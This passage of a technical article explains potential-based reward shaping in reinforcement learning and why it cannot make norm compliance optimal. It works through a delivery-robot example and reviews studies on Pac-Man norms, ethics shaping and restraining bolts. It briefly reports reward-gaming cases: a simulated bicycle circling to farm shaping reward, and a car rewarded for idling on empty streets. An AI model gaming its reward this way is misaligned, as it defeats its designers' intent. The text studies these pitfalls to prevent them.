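# Using potential-based reward shaping to favour norm-compliant actions in reinforcement learning

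## Background: rewards, action values and norms

Potential-based reward shaping is a method for training agents in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer gives a score, called the potential, to each state the agent can be in, or to each action it can take there. During training, the agent receives extra reward that depends on how the score changes from one step to the next. Designers usually use the method to speed up learning, but researchers who want agents to respect legal, social or ethical norms can also use it to favour compliant actions by giving those actions higher scores.

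### States, rewards and policies

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, s, and takes an action, a. The agent then receives a reward, r, and the environment moves to a next state, s′. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position, the actions its possible moves, and the reward a number of points for reaching the customer's door. One run from start to finish is an episode, and a state that ends the episode is a terminal state.

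The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function Pr(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and a function R(s, a, s′) for the reward on that transition. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Norms do not always fit this assumption, because whether an agent has broken a rule can depend on what it did earlier.

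A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. If the coming rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

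An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. Several policies can tie for that place.

Most of what follows turns on the state-action value, or Q-value. It is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following policy π:

Q^π(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

Q∗ denotes the Q-values of an optimal policy. An agent with access to Q∗ does not need to plan ahead, because it can take the action with the highest Q∗ value in its current state.

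Q-learning is a widely used way to estimate Q∗ from experience. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action, often starting from 0. After each step it moves the estimate for the action it has just taken some way towards a better-informed figure, namely the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

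The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate. The agent must also try actions that look poor, in case its estimates are wrong. A common scheme is ε-greedy choice, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, the estimates converge to Q∗. This guarantee holds when the Q-values are stored in a table with one entry per state-action pair. Large problems need a neural network instead of a table, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

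### A robot, a path and a lawn

For example, a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 when it reaches its goal and nothing before that, with γ = 0.9. From the start, it can reach the goal in four steps along a paved path or in two steps across a lawn, but a rule forbids crossing the lawn.

On the path the reward comes with the fourth step, after three steps of delay, so the path is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 at the start. On the lawn there is one step of delay, and the route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.00. Violation is ahead by 1.71. The full set of optimal Q-values is short enough to list:

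| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | take the path | Path 1 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Start | step onto the lawn | Lawn | 0 | 9.00 |
| Path 1 | go on | Path 2 | 0 | 8.10 |
| Path 2 | go on | Path 3 | 0 | 9.00 |
| Path 3 | go on | Goal | 10 | 10.00 |
| Lawn | go on | Goal | 10 | 10.00 |

The shortcut across the lawn is better by the robot's reward, and the robot also learns its value sooner. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and α = 0.5. On the first trip across the lawn, only the estimate for the last move changes, rising to 5. On the second trip, the robot raises the estimate for the step onto the lawn to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Along the path, value also spreads back from the last move by one move per trip, so the estimate for the first move stays at 0 until the fourth trip, when it rises to about 0.46.

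### Kinds of norm

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits behaviour, sometimes only under stated conditions. Norms may be legal (stop at a red light), social (keep to the right unless passing) or ethical (help an injured person); these examples come from *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026). Neufeld's earlier dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), treats all three alike and leaves aside which rules are truly ethical. This is sensible, since getting an agent to comply is much the same technical problem whatever the source of the rule.

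The notation comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. O(p) means that p is obligatory. F(p) means that p is forbidden, which is the same as O(¬p). Most norms are conditional. O(p | q) means that p is obligatory when q holds. An agent violates O(p | q) when q holds and p does not. Otherwise it complies, including when q does not hold and the norm is not in force.

Permission, P(p), has two senses. An action is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if it is an explicit exception to a prohibition. Most of this work is concerned with strong permission. For example, the lawn rule might include an exception that lets the robot cross the grass when roadworks block the path. A permission cannot be violated, so a robot that is allowed to cross the lawn does nothing wrong by taking another route.

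Some norms also have a time limit. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish maintenance obligations, under which p must hold in every state from a trigger until a deadline, from achievement obligations, under which p must become true at some point before the deadline. "Keep your warning light on until you are off the pavement" is a maintenance obligation, and "deliver the parcel before noon" is an achievement obligation. Missing the noon deadline is the result of a whole course of events rather than a single move, so to satisfy the Markov assumption, the robot's state has to include the time and whether it has delivered the parcel.

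Contrary-to-duty norms specify what to do once another norm has been broken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples: if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise, and if you return library books late, you should pay the fine. Such a norm might require the robot to leave the lawn by the nearest edge if it ends up there.

These norms are easy to understand but hard to formalise. The encyclopedia's main example is four sentences about a promise to help a friend. You ought to keep the promise (k). It ought to be that, if you keep it, you do not apologise (a). If you do not keep it, you ought to apologise. You do not keep it. Translated directly into standard deontic logic, the most familiar system, these become O(k), O(k → ¬a), ¬k → O(a), and ¬k. The first two formulas imply O(¬a), and the last two imply O(a). You therefore ought to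 apologise and ought not to, which is a contradiction in this system, although the four English sentences are consistent. Philosophers have worked on repairs at least since Roderick Chisholm's 1963 paper, and they still disagree about which is right.

A designer of learning agents needs to rank behaviour, but does not need a full logic to do so. Compliance comes first, then violation followed by the required remedy, then violation without it. The gap between the first two should depend on the norm. Neufeld distinguishes compensatory cases, where the remedy makes up for the breach and an agent could in principle repeat the breach whenever it was advantageous, from sub-ideal ones, where the breach remains bad and the remedy only prevents something worse. The standard example of a sub-ideal case is that one ought not to murder, but anyone who does murder ought to do it gently. A scheme that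 only sorts behaviour into "compliant" and "violating" cannot represent either kind of case.

Norms can apply to states of affairs (do not be on the lawn) or to actions (do not step onto it). In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) use norms on actions, each specific to a state and a task. They write O(a, s, t) when action a is obligatory in state s during task t, and P(a, s, t) when it is permitted. Their agent infers these norms by watching others who follow them. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a state, the agent treats that action as obligatory. If the demonstrators differ, it treats each of their actions as permitted. It treats any action it has not seen as forbidden. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that this deliberately strict inference will sometimes be wrong, since an action that every demonstrator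 takes may simply be the most efficient one. The format of the norms matters more here than how they are inferred because, within a task, each norm applies to a state-action pair, as a Q-value does.

### Why agents that maximise reward break norms

The robot's reward does not include the rule about the lawn. The learning algorithm uses only the 10 points and the discount, so a robot that learns perfectly will cross the grass every time.

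Neufeld and colleagues measured the same effect on a larger scale in a version of the arcade game Pac-Man. Their agent earns 10 points for each of 55 food pellets and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses a point per step. After eating one of two power pellets, it can eat the two ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers wrote norms for the game, including a "vegan" norm that forbids eating ghosts. Agents trained on the score alone, using two learning algorithms, won 84% and 85% of their games. They also committed between 64% and 94% of the possible violations, depending on the norm, and ate about 3.7 of a possible four ghosts per game.

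Agents scored much lower when they obeyed the vegan norm. With one of the two algorithms, agents trained under a penalty for eating ghosts almost never ate them and won 93% of games, more than before. But their average score, which is the measure the agent learns from, fell from 1,490 to 869 because eating ghosts had earned so many points.

Agents may also violate a norm when doing so earns no extra reward. Another norm in the same study obliges Pac-Man to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. The score-driven agents ate nearly every ghost they could, but still missed this deadline in 65% to 73% of games. A ghost earns 200 points both before and after the deadline, so the agents had hardly any reason to hurry. The vegan norm, like the one about the lawn, forbids something the reward favours, whereas the deadline concerns timing, which barely affects the reward. The researchers chose all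 the norms they tested to be difficult, so these rates show what happens when the reward does not encourage compliance, but not how often that happens elsewhere.

The learning process itself also causes violations. Scheutz and Little point out that an agent that learns about norms only through their effect on reward cannot yet tell which actions are allowed while it is learning. Random exploration causes further violations. For example, a robot whose Q-values already favour the path may explore with ε = 0.1. It then picks at random between its two moves on one start in ten, so it still sets off across the lawn on one start in twenty.

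### Two senses of "reward shaping"

One response is to change the reward, which is commonly called "reward shaping". Authors use the term in two easily confused senses.

Neufeld and colleagues use "reward shaping" in a loose sense, for any change to the reward signal that is meant to guide learning or alter behaviour. In this sense, a penalty of 2 for stepping onto the lawn is reward shaping, and so is a bonus for every step on the path.

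The strict sense goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) and their paper *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Here the designer does not choose the extra rewards one by one. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state, and the extra reward for a move from s to s′ is the difference between the two potentials, with the discount factor applied to the later one:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

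During training the agent learns from R + F instead of R alone. Suppose the designer gives the first path cell a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. Moving from the start to that cell then adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 to the reward, and moving on from it adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. A loose-sense bonus could add 0.9 for taking the path without the later −1, but a designer who uses a potential has to accept both.

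In the strict sense of the term, a fixed penalty for stepping onto the lawn is part of the base reward, not shaping. The base reward is the reward before any shaping, and it includes penalties for violations. The distinction matters because strict shaping was designed for policy invariance, which means that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The robot's optimal policy is to cross the lawn, and strict shaping would keep that policy optimal.

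## What a potential can and cannot change

Ng, Harada and Russell wanted policy invariance because agents had found ways to collect badly designed extra rewards instead of doing the task, most famously in a case involving a bicycle. In a method for teaching norms, however, policy invariance looks like a defect.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set an agent the task of balancing a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It received a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and no penalty on the rest.

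In lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Toryn Klassen quotes their account and shows the fault with a small example. The bicycle is in a row of positions with the goal at one end. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Now the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. By repeating this for ever, it can earn more than it would by reaching the goal.

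The designer can fix this by giving each position a potential 3 higher than the one before. A move forward still earns an extra 3, but a move back now loses an extra 3. Going forward and back loses 2 in total, as it did before the designer added anything.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the repair works in general. Take any Markov decision process with base reward R, and any bounded potential Φ on its states. Add the shaping reward F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every transition. Then every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R, and the other way round. (They were not the first to get this far: according to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.)

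The proof is mostly addition. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The shaping rewards for the first three steps, each with its discount, are:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step, times γ: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step, times γ²: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term of each line cancels the second term of the next. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains, and after T steps the sum is

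γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel in this telescoping sum, so the total depends only on where the agent started, where it is now and how many steps it took.

The first of the two remaining terms has to go as well. If the task runs for ever, γ^T shrinks towards 0 and takes the term with it, because Φ is bounded. If the task has an end, the designer can remove the term by giving every terminal state a potential of 0. What remains is −Φ(s₀). Writing G for the return under the base reward and G′ for the return under the shaped reward,

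G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The step from returns to Q-values is short. Q^π(s, a) is an average of returns that all start from s. Shaping lowers each of them by Φ(s), so it lowers the average by the same amount:

Q′^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

This holds for every policy, including the best one, so

Q′∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s)

The right-hand side subtracts a number that depends on the state but not on the action. All the Q-values in a state therefore shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

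The same equations show that shaping preserves more than the optimal policy. It also preserves the difference in value between any two actions in a state, and between any two policies. A policy that falls short of the optimum by a certain amount under the base reward therefore falls short by the same amount under the shaped reward. This holds whether or not the potential is sensible. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses this to justify taking potentials from a vision language model, since the order of the policies stays the same even if the model's scores are wrong.

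A loop can earn shaping reward, but no more than any other behaviour does. People sometimes explain the theorem by saying that a loop earns none, which Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out is too strong. Suppose γ = 0.9, the goal has a potential of 0, and every other state has a potential of −2. Each step that doesn't reach the goal then earns 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2, so a robot that circles forever collects 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + … = 2. A robot that takes two steps to the goal also collects 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.

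Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, checked the theorem numerically on a three-state task in which the best policy is to go forward twice. They tried four potentials, including one that was 0 everywhere and one that was up to twenty times as large as the base reward. The value of the starting state under the best policy ranged from −5.05 to 1.40, compared with 0.90 without shaping. Going forward twice was the best policy every time. A check on three states adds little to a proof, but it shows how much a potential can change a state's value without changing the best policy.

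### Why the robot still crosses the lawn

The delivery robot has a Q∗ value of 7.29 for taking the path and 9.00 for stepping onto the lawn. If its starting state has a potential of 2 and every other state has a potential of 0, either first move earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2, and later moves earn none. The values fall to 5.29 and 7.00, so the gap is still 1.71 and the robot still crosses the lawn.

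That potential was unlikely to help because it treats the two routes alike. A designer with the norm in mind would give the lawn a low potential, say −5, and leave everything else at 0. Stepping onto the grass now earns 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5, but moving from the lawn to the goal earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0 − (−5) = 5 on top of the usual 10. Discounted by one step, the bonus cancels the penalty, so the lawn route is still worth −4.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 9.00 at the start.

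| Potential | Take the path | Step onto the lawn | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 9.00 | 1.71 |
| Φ(start) = 2 | 5.29 | 7.00 | 1.71 |
| Φ(lawn) = −5 | 7.29 | 9.00 | 1.71 |

Making the potential more negative does not help. With a potential of −500 on the lawn, the agent loses 450 on entering and gains 500 one step later, so the gap is again 1.71. If the agent gets less reward by complying with a norm, no potential on states can make compliance optimal. Müller and Kudenko (2025) likewise point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the incentive to finish in a goal state has to come from the original reward, because shaping cannot create it.

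Added reward that is not potential-based can make an agent follow a norm even when this reduces its task reward, which a potential cannot do, but it does not always succeed. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), agents received added reward for actions that a model of social norms rated as acceptable. In one environment, they learned to take an acceptable route to the goal even though an unacceptable one was shorter. In another, they could earn the added reward only at the expense of the task reward, and two of the three techniques tested failed to handle this conflict.

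The theorem also protects against errors in the potential. Hounwanou and colleagues take their potential from a language model's scores, and they stress that these scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing which policies are optimal. The same would be true of a potential derived from a language model's reading of a traffic code. A misreading could not make dangerous driving optimal, but if careful driving was not already optimal, a perfect reading would not change that.

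### The converse and its qualification

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. If the designer knows nothing about the environment's transitions and rewards, a difference of potentials is the only kind of extra reward on transitions that is certain to be safe. For any other kind, there is some environment in which adding it leads the agent to a suboptimal policy.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, explain the reason by analogy with physics. The energy needed to climb a hill depends on the heights of the start and finish, not on the route. The total reward added by a potential is likewise independent of the route, as the telescoping sum shows. They prove that if the total of an added reward never depends on the route the agent takes from a given start, that reward must be a difference of potentials. Any other added reward therefore gives different totals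 on at least two routes from the same state. In an environment where the agent has to choose between two such routes and the base reward hardly separates them, the added reward decides the choice, and may decide it wrongly.

The original proof assumes that the designer cannot rule out any transition, even a jump from one corner of a map to the other. In practice, designers usually know more. For instance, they may know that a robot can move only to a neighbouring cell, but not where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues show that the converse still holds under this kind of partial knowledge, as long as the agent might have separate actions leading to any two different states that could come next.

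When the task is fully known, a change to the reward can preserve the optimal policy without being a difference of potentials. For the robot, a penalty of 1 for stepping onto the lawn is not a difference of potentials, because the lawn route loses 1 and the path loses nothing. The lawn is still worth more, at 8.00 against 7.29 for the path, so the optimal policy does not change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies, including changes that are not potential-based.

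Other researchers have made further assumptions under which more kinds of shaping reward preserve the optimal policies. Bahrpeyma describes a scheme by Forbes and colleagues in which an agent can earn bonuses for exploring, provided that a correction subtracts every bonus by the end of the episode. Such schemes help with exploration. They don't help when following a norm lowers the agent's total reward, because the optimal policies they preserve violate the norm.

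### Where a norm potential still matters

The theorem is about the end point of learning, not how long an agent takes to get there or how it behaves on the way. A norm potential can therefore affect which actions the agent tries during training, what it has learned if training stops before the optimum, and which policy it finds when several are equally good.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards from a potential Φ, while the other receives none but starts with an estimate that is higher by Φ(s) for every action in a state s. Given the same experience, the two agents change their estimates by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities under ε-greedy and the other common rules, which depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state. A potential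 on states therefore affects training in the same way as a change to the starting estimates, which the agent gradually corrects as it learns.

A potential on states cannot stop the robot's first violation. It adds the same amount to the initial value of every action in the starting state, so the robot has no reason to prefer the path until it has tried the lawn and seen where it leads. To influence the first step, the potential must be defined on actions.

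The potential's influence can last for some time after the first step, though. In the example with the potential of −5 on the lawn, let all estimates start at 0, with a learning rate of 0.5 and ε = 0.1. If the robot crosses the lawn on its first trip, stepping onto the grass earns −4.5, so the estimate for that move falls to −2.25, while the estimate for the path is still 0. From then on the robot takes the path, except on the one start in twenty when random exploration sends it across the grass.

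With each of these crossings, the robot's estimate for stepping onto the lawn takes in more of the refund on the far side. The estimate rises to 0, then 2.81, 5.06, 6.61 and, on the sixth crossing, 7.59. It then exceeds the estimate for the path, which has settled near 7.29. The sixth crossing comes after about a hundred starts on average, and from then on the robot chooses the lawn whenever it is not exploring. Without the potential, the lawn could have the higher estimate after only two crossings.

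So with the potential, the robot commits only about six violations in about a hundred starts, and then it crosses the lawn almost every time. Whether this is useful depends on where the robot trains. In a simulator, it may not matter how often the robot tramples the grass. On a real lawn, or next to people, having fewer violations during training is a benefit in itself. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* gives apprenticeship learning as a setting where this matters. One of the techniques tested there, which was not potential-based shaping, made agents two to six times more norm-compliant throughout training but lowered their task reward.

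In the same example, a designer who stopped training after fifty starts would probably have a robot that keeps to the path. The robot would do so only because it had not yet learned the value of the shortcut, but the designer might conclude that it had learned the rule. Further training would undo the compliance, although practitioners normally expect more training to improve an agent.

Training often stops short of the optimum, however, and on large problems may never reach it. In a small example, Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using V∗(s), the value of the best action in each state, which ought to be the best possible potential on states. With initial Q-values of −1 or 1, the agents had still not converged after 100,000 steps. With initial values of 0, they converged quickly, though they took many more steps to become stable. The optimal policy was the same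 in all these runs, so the theorem does not predict the difference.

V∗ also shows that faster learning can conflict with norm compliance. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested it as a potential because it leaves the agent little to learn. Every optimal action gets a shaped value of 0, and every other action gets less. For the robot, V∗ is 9.00 at the start, 8.10 on the first path cell and 10.00 on the lawn. The shaping reward is 0.9 × 8.10 − 9.00 = −1.71 for stepping onto the path and 0.9 × 10.00 − 9.00 = 0 for stepping onto the lawn, so this potential favours crossing the lawn.

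A potential that favours the path is a poor one by this standard. Hounwanou and colleagues reassure readers that a poor potential can only slow learning. When following a norm reduces reward, that slowing is the only benefit a norm potential can offer, because it works by delaying the agent's discovery that violating the norm earns more reward.

Nobody can say in general how long the delay will be. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, note that the theorem gives no guidance on which potential to choose. They had some success using the agent's own current value estimates, which sped up training on a set of 40 Atari games, but they tuned the strength of the shaping for each game. Shaping can also slow training. Wiewiora warns that in tasks with a goal, an agent whose initial estimates are too low may take exponentially long in the number of states and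 actions to reach the goal even once. A designer who gives low scores to large parts of the map to promote a norm could therefore end up with an agent that follows the norm but delivers no parcels.

Shaping has better prospects when compliance does not reduce the return. Suppose the grass is so wet that crossing the lawn also takes four steps. Both routes are then worth 7.29 and are optimal. Shaping preserves the tie, but the robot still has to settle on one route, and its early estimates help to decide which. With a potential of −5 on the lawn, a single crossing is enough to make the robot's estimate for the lawn lower than its estimate for the path. The robot then takes the path more often, so its estimate for the path approaches 7.29 sooner. Because the potential and the base reward do not conflict, more training gives the robot no reason to switch.

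Still, once both estimates are close to 7.29, the path's lead is so small that in an environment with some randomness, a run of luck on the lawn could reverse it. The designer can break the tie permanently by adding a small penalty for the lawn to the base reward. If the grass dries out and the lawn takes two steps again, the penalty has to exceed 1.71 to keep the robot off it.

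## Choosing between a penalty, a potential and a hard constraint

The designer first has to decide whether the agent may ever break the norm to do better at the task. Adding a potential doesn't change which policies are optimal under the base reward, so a fully trained agent still breaks the norm wherever doing so yields more base reward. To give the norm more force, the designer can add a penalty for violations to the base reward, rank compliance above the task so that no amount of task reward can justify a violation, or install a shield, which stops the agent from taking forbidden actions.

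| Method | When the task overrules the norm | What the fully trained robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | Whenever violation pays more | Crosses the lawn |
| Penalty | When violation gains more than the penalty costs | Takes the path if the penalty is above 1.71 |
| Ranking | Never | Takes the path |
| Shield | Never, while the filter is running | Takes the path |

Some norms are meant to give way to convenience. People often don't keep to the right when it is inconvenient, for example, and a potential may be enough for a norm like that. A penalty suits a norm like returning library books on time, where the fine works more like a price and a reader may decide to keep the book and pay. A norm against running over pedestrians calls for a hard constraint, since hardly anyone would accept a price for breaking it.

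The choice also depends on how confident the designer is in the rule. A mistake in a potential slows learning, but a mistake in a penalty, a ranking or a shield can permanently change what the agent does.

### The break-even penalty

The lawn is worth 9.00 to the robot and the path 7.29. A penalty on the first step onto the grass is subtracted in full from the lawn's value, so any penalty above 1.71 makes the path optimal. A penalty of 2 reduces the lawn's value to 7.00, below the path's 7.29, but a penalty of 1.5 reduces it only to 7.50, so the robot still crosses the lawn.

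The break-even penalty depends on the task. If a delivery earns 20 points instead of 10, the lawn's advantage doubles to 3.42, and a penalty of 2 no longer keeps the robot off the grass. With the original 10 points and a discount factor of 0.8, the advantage is 2.88, because heavier discounting makes a shortcut more attractive. With the original discount factor of 0.9, if the robot receives the penalty only when it leaves the lawn, one step later, discounting shrinks the penalty, which then has to exceed 1.71 / 0.9 = 1.90.

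The penalty also has to be larger when a route breaks the norm only some of the time. Suppose a route along the edge of the lawn is as quick as the shortcut but puts a wheel on the grass on only one trip in ten. The robot then incurs a tenth of the penalty per trip on average, so the penalty has to exceed 17.1.

A very large penalty avoids these calculations, but it can stop the robot from making the delivery at all if the path carries a risk of violation. The path in the original example carries no such risk, so the penalty does no harm there. If the robot instead had a 1% chance of slipping onto the grass as it set off along the path, a penalty of 1,000 would reduce its return by 10 points on average. That is more than the delivery is worth, so a robot that could stay at the start would never leave.

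### Adding a potential to a penalty

The policy-invariance theorem applies to any base reward, including one that contains a penalty. A designer can therefore use the penalty to make compliance optimal and a potential to help the agent learn to comply sooner. The potential is most useful when the penalty comes long after the violation.

Suppose the robot receives its penalty of 2 only at the far edge of the lawn. The last move then earns 8, and the lawn is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.20, just below the path's 7.29. The path is optimal, but the robot may take a long time to learn this. With the same learning settings as before, the estimate for stepping onto the lawn is 1.8 after two crossings, while the estimate for the path stays at 0 until the fourth trip along it. If the robot makes its two crossings first, it will then choose the lawn on nineteen starts out of twenty. The path's estimate passes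 7.20 only after sixteen trips along it. Because the robot takes the path on one start in twenty, this requires about 320 starts, and the robot breaks the rule on about 300 of them.

With the earlier potential of −5 added on the lawn, a single crossing still turns the robot to the path. Later crossings slowly raise the lawn's estimate again, but this time only towards 7.20. By then the path's estimate has normally settled near 7.29, so the robot continues to favour the path. Over the same 320 starts, it crosses the lawn about 17 times.

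The potential can also hide a penalty that is too small, such as 1 on the first step, because the robot keeps to the path early in training before switching away from it. A designer should therefore calculate the penalty from the base reward alone, not from this early behaviour.

### Norm rewards that are not potentials

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) use records of ordinary human behaviour so that the designer doesn't have to write down norms. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing. Their method, ethics shaping, compares the agent's policy with a policy estimated from human data. The agent loses reward for an action that people hardly ever take if its policy makes that action more likely than the human policy does, and gains reward for an action that people strongly favour if its policy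 makes that action less likely. The size of the adjustment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, times a constant that the designer chooses.

In one test, a robot had to fetch milk from the far corner of a 10-by-10 room containing 16 babies, five of them crying. It earned 20 points for reaching the milk and lost one point for each step that did not reach it. The simulated people in the data usually walked around the quiet babies and stopped to comfort the crying ones. Agents trained with ethics shaping learned to do the same, and comforted more babies than the simulated people did. In a driving test, agents trained this way hit far fewer injured cats, with no significant difference in collisions with other cars.

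Compliance is easy in the milk test. Wu and Lin expect some of the 48,620 shortest routes to the milk to avoid the quiet babies and pass many of the crying ones. The agent can then behave well with almost no detour, and a potential might have been enough to favour that behaviour. Wu and Lin also generated the human data synthetically, from random walks that obeyed the ethical rules 95% of the time. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn rules from such data, but not that real records of behaviour contain them.

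Ethics shaping also has no break-even calculation, because the added reward depends on the agent's current policy and so changes as the agent learns. Without a fixed reward, the designer can't work out an optimal policy in advance.

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* replaces records of behaviour with a text classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one. Two of the three techniques it tests multiply the task reward by the classifier's score for the chosen action. Both failed in a post office environment where compliance interfered with the task, partly because helping a customer earned no task reward, so multiplying by the score still gave zero. The third technique leaves the reward unchanged and uses the score to re-rank the actions when the agent chooses. With it, the agent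 did help people, but it earned only about 40% of the highest task score observed.

The classifier was unreliable on some of the norms. Averaged over three descriptions of the act, it gave "shoot robbers" a slightly higher score for being acceptable (0.32) than for being unacceptable (0.29). In one environment, rewording the actions was enough to make the agent mix good and bad behaviour.

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) argue in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* that agents that copy others without judging them may perpetuate existing injustices. Their more recent method, PriENE, uses no examples of human conduct. Instead, each agent checks the effect of its last action against three principles. The utilitarian check measures everyone's total well-being, the maximin check measures the well-being of the worst-off, and the egalitarian check measures how far individuals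 are from the average. Each check gives a sanction that shows whether the result improved, worsened or stayed the same. The agent adds the mean of the three sanctions, F, to its reward r, giving r′ = r + F.

Woodgate and Ajmeri tested PriENE on simulated agents that gather berries and can throw them to one another. Compared with purely self-interested agents, PriENE agents had less inequality (a Gini index of 0.37 against 0.43), more berries in total (78.6 against 69.1) and longer episodes. Agents that followed only the egalitarian principle had almost the same inequality as PriENE agents, at 0.38, and a better outcome for the worst-off. The results are preliminary, and several of the differences between PriENE agents and agents that followed a single principle are small.

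PriENE compares a score before and after each action, as potential-based shaping does, but its sanction records only the direction of the change, not its size, so the sanctions do not cancel over a loop. Suppose total well-being rises in three small steps and then falls back in one large one. If each rise counts as +1 and each fall as −1, the agent gains 2 from the utilitarian check on every round, although nobody is better off. The same fault made the bicycle go round in circles. A designer could avoid it by using total well-being itself as the potential, but the shaping could then no longer make generosity optimal where selfishness earns more reward.

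### Restraining bolts

When a norm already exists in writing, the designer can attach a penalty to it directly. The restraining bolt, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this with formulas of temporal logic, which describe sequences of steps using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, the robot breaks the lawn rule if "eventually, the robot is on the lawn" is true of its trip, and it misses the noon deadline if "the parcel is undelivered until noon" is true.

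A program translates each formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states during the trip. The automaton for the deadline, for example, tracks whether the robot has delivered the parcel. When an automaton reaches a final state, its formula has come true and the agent receives the number attached to the formula. The agent observes the states of the automata along with its environment, which restores the Markov assumption for norms that depend on the past. This enlarges the state space, which can grow exponentially with the number of norms.

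De Giacomo and colleagues designed the restraining bolt for safety rules and gave the agent a reward whenever a formula was true. This works badly for conditional norms. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. In logic, this conditional is also true when there are no pedestrians, so the car earns reward for driving around empty streets and has an incentive not to reach its destination.

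The delivery robot shows how narrow the designer's choice can be. Suppose it can also wait at the start, and that it earns a bonus on every step except the one that takes it onto the lawn:

| Bonus per step | Take the path | Cross the lawn | Wait for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.01 | **9.45** | 5.00 |
| 1 | **10.73** | 9.90 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 14.17 | 10.80 | **20.00** |

The robot stays off the grass and still makes deliveries only if the bonus is between about 0.67 and 1.11. A smaller bonus does not keep it off the grass, and a larger one stops it from delivering anything.

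In some tasks no bonus works. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) describes a merchant who collects wood and ore to sell at a market but is forbidden to cut trees. Extracting a resource earns 50 points and selling it earns another 100. At the start, bandits are attacking the merchant, who can fight them off or keep trying to escape. Escape never succeeds, but the merchant can stay where it is for 15 attempts without breaking any rule before it receives a penalty of 50.

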